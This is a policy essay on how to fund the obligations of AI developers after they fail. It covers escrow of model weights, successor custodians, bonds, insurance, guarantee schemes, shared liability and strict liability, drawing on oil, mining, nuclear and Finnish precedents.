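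Humane's AI Pin shows how a buyer can acquire a company's valuable assets without taking on its customers. The pin was a wearable assistant that cost $699 at launch. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy much of Humane's technology and hire many of its staff for $116 million, but it did not take over the pin. Ten days after the announcement, the pins lost most of their functions. Only recent buyers could get a refund.

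A modest reserve might have helped some of these users a lot. If each of 350 people with an implant needed $5,000 of support a year, ten years would cost $17.5 million. But the money would have been of little use without the designs, the software and someone who understood them.

### What a successor operator would need besides money

A successor operator would need the model's weights, which might not be available after a bankruptcy. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy with a custodian before releasing the model, and the custodian and the regulator could each hold part of the key. Software companies already use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a third party stores a supplier's source code and gives it to customers if the supplier fails. An extra copy increases the risk of theft, so the custodian should keep it offline.

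The custodian should also check that the copy works. It could run the copy on a few hundred fixed questions and compare the answers with those of the model in service. Otherwise, a missing file might go unnoticed until the developer's engineers had left.

Besides the weights, the successor would need the code that runs the model, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the tools that detect misuse. Without the filters, it might offer the public a more dangerous product than the one it took over. The developer should therefore update the deposited code whenever it makes a significant change.

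Staff are harder to secure in advance. The best engineers are likely to find other jobs as soon as a developer gets into difficulty, and nobody can force them to stay. The reserve could pay for short contracts that begin when the developer fails. Keeping five engineers for six months, each at a rate of 1 million dollars a year, would cost 2.5 million dollars. They could train the successor's staff and write down whatever the manuals left out.

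Computing power should be affordable if the successor only investigates incidents and does not serve customers. The model in the earlier example has a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take at least 15 chips. Renting 16 at an assumed price of 3 dollars an hour each would cost about 420,000 dollars a year.

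The successor would need its own contract for those chips. Spencer Fane ranks a failed AI company's contracts for servers and computing power just behind its data in value, so creditors would probably want to sell them too.

An AI regulator would also need legal authority from the first day to take control of the weights, examine user logs and order other companies to stop running the model. When American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, depositors could get at their money the following Monday because the law already gave the deposit insurer the power to take over a failed bank.

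Finland's procedure would be much too slow for a failing AI developer. The authorities have to issue an order, wait to see whether the company obeys it, and then bring the matter to the government. The company then gets another three months to pay. By that time, a developer's unpaid security staff might have left.

The law should also separate the successor's duties from the failed company's debts. In Finland, the state takes over the remaining waste work, but the company still has to pay for it. If a successor were liable for every harm the model had caused before the takeover, few organisations would agree to take on the role.

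### A government institute, a rival or a nonprofit

A government institute would be the easiest successor to give legal powers to, and it could not go bankrupt in the same slump as the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute already employs people who test advanced models. But testing a model for a few weeks is different from guarding it for ten years, and public salaries may be too low to attract enough security engineers. People would also worry that a government holding the weights of a powerful model might use it for surveillance or cyberattacks.

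A rival developer would already have the staff, computers and secure buildings. It could probably start within days and would charge less than an organisation that had to build everything from scratch. But it would gain access to the failed developer's most valuable secrets, and it would have a reason to shut the old model down quickly and sell its own to the customers. If a slump had ruined the first developer, the rival might be in trouble too.

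The regulator could reduce a rival developer's conflict of interest by paying it to store encrypted weights that it could not open. The rival could then guard the model but not investigate how it behaved. A cloud company with no competing model might be a better choice for storage, though most of the largest ones have competing models.

A nonprofit custodian would have less reason to exploit the weights. Alberta has used a nonprofit for oil and gas wells since the early 2000s. Its Orphan Well Association, funded mostly by an industry levy, closes wells that have no solvent owner. The provincial regulator decides which wells qualify and keeps the legal powers.

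The association's thousands of wells give its staff steady work and experience. An AI custodian might wait years for its first failed developer. In the meantime, it could store and test model copies deposited by developers still in business, who would pay a fee for the service. It would still struggle to match the security of a large company.

A public regulator should probably hold the legal powers, decide whether to take over, and contract an experienced company to guard the weights. A nonprofit or university could keep the records and arrange access for researchers and courts. The regulator should sign these contracts before any developer fails and test them with a yearly exercise, because it would have little time to negotiate afterwards.

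### A developer that fails in its first year

An early failure is the hardest case for a fund, because the developer has released a model but paid in very little. Suppose the developer of the invented model, which has obligations of 600 million dollars, follows the 18-month payment schedule described earlier. It pays 100 million at the end of each quarter and provides collateral for the rest of the required 660 million. The table shows how much a successor would have if the developer failed just after each payment.

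| Payments made before failure | Cash in the fund (million dollars) | Collateral (million dollars) | Total if the collateral pays half (million dollars) | Years of work that total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 660 | 330 | 16.5 |
| One | 100 | 560 | 380 | 19 |
| Two | 200 | 460 | 430 | 21.5 |
| Three | 300 | 360 | 480 | 24 |

If the collateral pays in full, the successor has 660 million dollars whenever the developer fails, which is enough for the planned 30 years with 10% to spare. If the collateral is worthless, a developer that fails before its first payment leaves the successor nothing.

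A cash payment before release would make the successor less dependent on the collateral. The payment should at least cover an orderly shutdown. In the example, the successor could spend 20 million dollars in the first year on running everything as planned while customers moved to other models. It would then delete the weights and order the companies running the model on their own servers to do the same. Over the following nine years, keeping records and paying for supervision would cost another 3 million a year, or 27 million in total.

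The total is 47 million dollars, or about 59 million with Finland's 25% margin for the extra cost of a takeover. A start-up is much more likely to find 59 million dollars than 660 million. Collateral could cover the rest, or rival developers could share part of the risk through a guarantee scheme.

The low cost of a shutdown also casts doubt on the 600 million dollar estimate. If a successor could safely end the work after ten years for 47 million, the regulator should ask why the developer's plan needs 30 years of monitoring. There may be a good reason, such as hospitals needing several years to replace the model or courts needing a working copy as evidence. If there isn't, the regulator could approve a cheaper plan and set the assessed liability closer to the cost of a shutdown.

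A quick shutdown would not work for every model. If a thief has already copied the weights, deleting the developer's copies will not remove the danger, and the successor may still need money for monitoring. The same is true of open-weight models, so their developers would have to pay in full before release.

Some start-ups could not raise even the cost of a shutdown. The regulator could let such a company release its model to a limited number of customers, through servers that another firm controls and can switch off. The company could take on more customers as its payments into the reserve built up. This would slow some promising businesses, but a developer is not ready to offer a model to millions of people until it can afford to switch it off safely.

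## Bonds, insurance, guarantee schemes and superfunds compared

Bonds, insurance, guarantee schemes, superfunds and stricter liability are alternatives to a fund for securing money from AI developers. American regulators already require bonds from oil and mining companies, and researchers and campaigners have proposed the others for AI. Most of the AI proposals would compensate people after an accident, whereas a Finnish-style fund would pay for planned work. Bonds are the closest alternative because they also cover planned work.

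### Bonds for oil wells and mines

With a bond, a third party, usually an insurer or a bank, promises to pay the government if a company does not clean up its site. The company pays a yearly fee for this promise and keeps the rest of its money in the business.

The US Bureau of Land Management requires bonds from companies that drill for oil and gas on federal land. In 2019 the average bond was worth $2,122 per well, according to Government Accountability Office figures in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*. Plugging a well and restoring the land cost between $20,000 and $145,000. For 99.5% of the wells, the bond would not cover even the lower amount.

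The bonds were so small because the bureau had not changed its minimums for decades. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*, the bureau set the minimum for all of a company's wells in one state at $25,000 in 1951, and the minimum for a single lease at $10,000 in 1960. The 1960 amount would be more than $100,000 in today's money. A company with 100 wells in one state could meet the statewide minimum with $250 per well.

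When a company fails and its bond is too small, its wells become "orphaned" and the government may have to pay for the clean-up. GAO found that the bureau had identified 89 new orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019. Officials estimated that cleaning up orphaned wells and inactive wells at risk of becoming orphaned could cost about $46 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report urges BLM to increase bonds for onshore federal leases*.

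Older wells make the problem much bigger. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites an estimate that federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 orphan wells on record by the end of 2021. At the group's average clean-up cost of $71,000 per well, cleaning them up would cost about $1.1 billion. The true number of orphan wells is probably higher, since many are undocumented.

In April 2024 the bureau raised the minimums to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, and stopped accepting a single bond for all of a company's wells nationwide. By July 2026 the bureau had proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000, and was asking for comments on whether to restore nationwide bonds.

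Even the 2024 rule left a large gap between bonds and plugging costs, because a company with 100 wells in a state could meet the new minimum with $5,000 per well. The bureau can ask for more than the minimum, but a fixed amount doesn't rise with the number of wells or the cost of plugging them. An AI law should set each developer's bond as a percentage of its assessed liability, as Finland does with collateral. A government could still weaken the rule, but it would have to change the law openly instead of letting inflation erode the bond.

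Coal mining shows the danger of relying on a company's own promise. Some American states let large coal companies "self-bond", or guarantee their own clean-up costs on the strength of their finances. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. The companies later replaced most of these bonds with better security, but until then the states were relying on promises from bankrupt companies.

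A large AI developer could make the same argument for guaranteeing its own obligations. Anthropic's value on its first day of trading was almost 3,000 times the $600 million liability in the earlier example. But a developer's own guarantee is worth least when the developer fails, so a regulator should accept guarantees only from banks or insurers that could survive a slump in AI.

These guarantors might also refuse to renew a bond once a developer is in trouble, so the law should let the regulator cash an expiring bond unless the developer replaces it in time.

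### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers of the most advanced models would alone be liable to the victims, even if they had done nothing wrong, and the law would cap their liability. American nuclear operators work under similar rules.

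A liability cap may encourage less recklessness than it seems to, because, as Trout points out, a company's liability is already limited by what it can pay. If a developer with $5 billion in assets caused $100 billion of damage, victims would recover at most $5 billion under unlimited liability, but $20 billion under a cap of that amount with compulsory insurance to match. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

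The proposal is also meant to correct for developers' optimism. The developers that most underestimate the risks may be the most successful, because they move fastest. An insurance premium turns a distant, uncertain cost into one the developer has to pay now.

Trout expects insurers to make developers safer as well. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors and share their recommendations with the operators. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities also requires its members to join an industry safety body. When a power company ignored that body's warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives.

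Insurance has been less effective in computer security. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and often reimbursed ransom payments. Trout answers that AI insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover catastrophes, so they would not compete in this way. That is plausible, but it assumes that insurers want to offer the cover at all.

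If a developer fails, its insurer pays for the harm the policy covers, but many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a developer closes in 2030 and a victim sues in 2032, the policy may have ended. Companies can often buy extra cover for late claims, and an AI fund could count this among the planned costs of closing down. Cover costing $2 million a year for ten years would add $20 million to the assessed liability.

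### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

CSIS notes that the American nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors under a single regulator, and that an accident at one plant causes one localised loss. But an AI model may be part of thousands of companies' products, so one fault could harm people in many places and industries at once.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident and who should be liable for it. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable, and the operator is normally a large company. The equivalent of the operator in AI might be a start-up that has built a medical chatbot on somebody else's model and could never pay for a catastrophe. Trout largely avoids this problem by making the model's original developer liable, but Tran also worries that strict liability for risks a developer cannot predict or prevent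 would slow the industry.

Tran also objects to the government's role. In nuclear power, governments cover losses beyond the private insurance. Under the Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, another €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries together. Poorer countries might be unable to match those amounts for AI. Taxpayers could also pay for losses while private companies kept the profits, which is harder to justify for commercial AI than for vaccines.

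These criticisms have less force against a fund for planned work. A regulator does not have to define an AI catastrophe to require a developer to keep its records for ten years or guard a set of weights. Each obligation also has a single payer, even if many other companies use the model.

### Will insurers cover AI?

OpenAI had secured about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to a 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor noted that people familiar with the matter disagreed about the figure. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a single copyright case.

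Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had also not paid the whole copyright settlement.

Ordinary businesses may soon find it harder to insure their use of AI. By April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report cited by CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI-related damage but has said it has no current plans to do so.

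CSIS gives good reasons for the insurers' caution. Past losses are a poor guide to a typical claim, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Insurers also cannot easily see how their customers use AI. They most fear that one fault in a popular model will lead to thousands of claims at once, which would defeat the purpose of spreading risk over many customers.

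A small market for AI insurance exists. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. The Underwriting Company requires customers to meet a safety standard, and outside testers check every quarter that they do.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a specialised market to develop as one did for cyber insurance. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that insurers may struggle to enforce AI exclusions when nobody can prove whether, for example, a hacker used AI. Abraham and Sharkey may be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. CSIS's bleaker account also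 deserves some caution, because it recommends licensed AI inspectors, which its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, promotes.

Some developers have considered insuring themselves. A company can do this by setting up and funding its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive. This helps with ordinary lawsuits, but it adds no money from outside the group unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers. If the captive lent its money back to the parent company, it could also repeat the problem with Finland's loans.

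A law requiring $20 billion of insurance would therefore not work today, because developers could not buy it. CSIS suggests preparing for government support based on the American nuclear scheme, in which each operator buys insurance, all the operators share the next part of the cost, and the government provides a backstop for losses above that. An industry report cited by CSIS outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Even $500 million is more than OpenAI was reportedly able to buy. If the pool were $20 billion and an accident cost $30 billion, the government would be left with the remaining $9.5 billion.

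Bonds for planned work may still be available even though accident insurance is scarce. A bank that guarantees a developer's record-keeping or security costs has to judge whether the developer will go bankrupt and how much the work will cost, which is much closer to ordinary lending than predicting what the model might do.

### Guarantee schemes

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a guarantee scheme for people who are harmed by AI but have little chance of winning in court. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways nobody expected. The scheme would pay these victims without a long lawsuit, much as deposit guarantees pay the customers of a failed bank. Anyone who accepted the money would give up the right to sue.

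The scheme would collect money from the AI industry in advance. Membership would be compulsory, because otherwise the riskiest companies would be the keenest to join. Riskier companies would also pay more. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer separate schemes for different industries, so that a medical AI company would not subsidise a maker of self-driving cars.

A scheme that collects money in advance may take more than it needs, because nobody knows how many claims there will be. But waiting until after an accident would mean charging companies when they might already be in difficulty. Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered a crisis large enough to empty the scheme highly unlikely. That was reasonable in 2020, but it is harder to accept now that so many businesses depend on a few models.

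A guarantee scheme can still pay a failed developer's victims from other companies' contributions, but this weakens developers' incentive to be careful. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that existing no-fault accident insurance can encourage carelessness, which is one reason they want contributions to depend on risk. A Finnish-style fund, in which each company has its own account, weakens the incentive less but cannot help when an account runs short.

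### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. The proposal follows the American system in which surviving insurers help pay a failed insurer's customers.

Suppose an accident causes $50 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $10 billion. The other developers cover the remaining $40 billion in proportion to their risk, so a rival that accounts for a quarter of their total risk pays $10 billion. Friedman argues that this shared liability would make developers monitor one another and share their safety research.

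Measuring risk would be difficult. Friedman suggests a formula based partly on computing power and revenue, but a careful developer may have more of both than a reckless one. Unless the formula also rewarded good safety practices, a developer could reduce its share only by shrinking. Competition law might also limit how much information rivals could exchange.

The larger danger is that one failure would cause others. A $10 billion bill could ruin a developer that was already losing money, and the survivors would then have to pay more. Friedman's proposal can work alongside insurance, which would leave less for rivals to pay.

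Sharing the cost would be safer for planned work, because the amounts are smaller and known in advance. In the earlier example, a developer that failed before its first payment left $330 million if its collateral paid half, $270 million less than the full plan would cost. Five rivals of equal size could cover that shortfall by paying $54 million each over several years. Friedman does not propose this use, but it would pay for work that separate accounts can leave unfunded.

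### An AI superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that AI companies repay governments for the public costs they cause. The proposal is based on a 2024 Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for part of what climate change costs the state. The Vermont law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions over about twenty years, whether or not they did anything illegal.

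An AI superfund might charge developers for part of the cost of recovering from cyberattacks that their models made possible. Frazier would also have the fund charge large companies that replace workers with AI too quickly, to help pay for retraining and support. That charge might lead companies to introduce AI more gradually.

The hardest part is working out which company caused which harm. Scientists can estimate a company's emissions from the fuel it sold, but an attacker may have used several AI models or none, and job losses have many causes. Frazier admits it is a big assumption that investigators could trace the costs fairly. Frazier also expected years of litigation over the Vermont law, which the federal government sued to block in 2025.

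Because a superfund of this kind bills companies after the damage, it doesn't protect the public from a developer that has already failed. The state would have to pay that company's share or charge the others more. Governments may still find it useful for recovering money from large companies that survive, especially for costs that no individual victim could claim in court.

### The strict liability bill

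In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Smaller incidents within a 12-month period can be combined to meet the threshold.

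The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations in a training run and control a highly capable model. If several of them contributed to the model that caused the harm, a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers pay for a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) states that start-ups are not covered, but the bill has no exemption based on a company's age or size, and a well-funded start-up could pass the computing threshold.

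The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, even if somebody else had modified the model. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. A catastrophe at the end of the fifth year could lead to a lawsuit about 11 years after release, or later if the injury took time to appear.

The five-year limit may create a loophole. The bill's general rule has no time limit, and it is unclear whether that rule still applies to an open-weight model after five years. If it does not, a developer could limit its liability for an old closed model by publishing the weights. The bill should state that publishing a model never shortens the developer's existing liability.

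Five years would also be a convenient period for public monitoring of open-weight models. The developer would pay for the monitoring before release and remain liable for catastrophes during those five years. Monitors might spot misuse early enough to prevent some catastrophes.

The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or reserves, so it would do little to deter a judgment-proof developer. Strict liability therefore needs compulsory insurance or another source of funds, at least for developers that could not pay a large claim.

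### Objections to a compulsory fund

The most serious objection is that a fund would hurt small developers. A large company might barely notice a $600 million payment that would stop a start-up from releasing its model. Regulators face the same complaint about bonds. When GAO asked Native American tribes about raising the bonds for oil wells on tribal land, several worried that companies would stop leasing the land.

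If each developer paid according to its obligations, a company with a limited product and few records to keep would owe little. A threshold could exempt models that pose no serious danger. But a fund is meant to cover developers such as a small company with a dangerous model, which is more likely to fail and leave the work to others. Some of these companies would have to find a partner, start with fewer customers or drop the model. That would reduce competition, and a government should accept this loss only where leaving the work unfinished would be dangerous.

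A fund would probably also raise prices, though not by much. If customers paid for the whole $600 million in the earlier example, the price would rise by 10%. Securing only the $59 million cost of an orderly shutdown would add about 1%. If AI prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a 10% increase would mean they reached any given level only about two weeks later.

If the developer survived, it would have to spend most of that charge later anyway, so the extra cost comes from setting the money aside early. If a developer could earn 10% a year on its own investments and the fund earned 2%, holding $600 million in the fund would cost it $48 million a year. That is a good reason not to demand a larger reserve than the work needs.

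Finally, a developer that has paid into a fund may feel that it has bought its way out of its duties. In one experiment, Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

The Finnish method reduces this risk, because a company gets its money back only as it does the work, and still owes the cost if the state takes over. An AI developer's charge would rise if it neglected its models. The objection is stronger for non-refundable payments, such as Germany's one-off payment or the proposed charge for monitoring open weights. Paying for monitoring should therefore not release an open-weight developer from liability for harm.

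### Combining them with a fund

A developer should not have to secure the same obligations twice. If a law required both a full fund and a full bond for $600 million of obligations, the developer would have to provide $1.2 billion in security. The Finnish formula avoids this by reducing the collateral as the fund grows.

Accident insurance would add protection that the fund lacks, as long as the fund never paid compensation to victims. If it did, one large claim could use up the money for guarding the weights. A guarantee scheme could help victims whom neither the courts nor an insurer would compensate, and shared liability could cover a catastrophe's losses above the insurance limit. If a superfund also charged developers for monitoring, it should deduct whatever each developer had already paid into its own reserve for the same work.

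| Instrument | What it pays for | Who pays if the developer fails | Incentive for developers | Use alongside a fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-style fund | Planned work after release | The developer's own holding and collateral | Finish the work and get money back | Not applicable |
| Bond | Planned work | The bank or insurer that guaranteed it | Do the work and keep the guarantor's fee low | Useful while the fund builds up; a duplicate if both cover the full cost |
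| Compulsory accident insurance | Harm to other people, up to a cap | The insurer, if the policy still applies | Take care to lower the premium, if insurers can judge the risk | Useful; the fund could pay for cover after closure |
| Guarantee scheme | Harm that victims cannot recover in court | Other developers, through their contributions | Weak unless riskier companies pay more | Useful for victims whom insurance does not cover |
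| Shared liability | Catastrophic harm beyond what the developer can pay | Rival developers | Monitor rivals and share safety research | Useful above insurance; could also cover unfinished planned work |
| AI superfund | Public costs that AI has already caused | The state or the surviving companies | Avoid harm that the state could trace | A duplicate if it charges for the same monitoring |
| Strict liability | Nothing in advance; it decides who owes compensation | Any insurer or other liable developer; otherwise victims go unpaid | Make models safer, up to the value of the company's assets | Useful, but needs insurance behind it |
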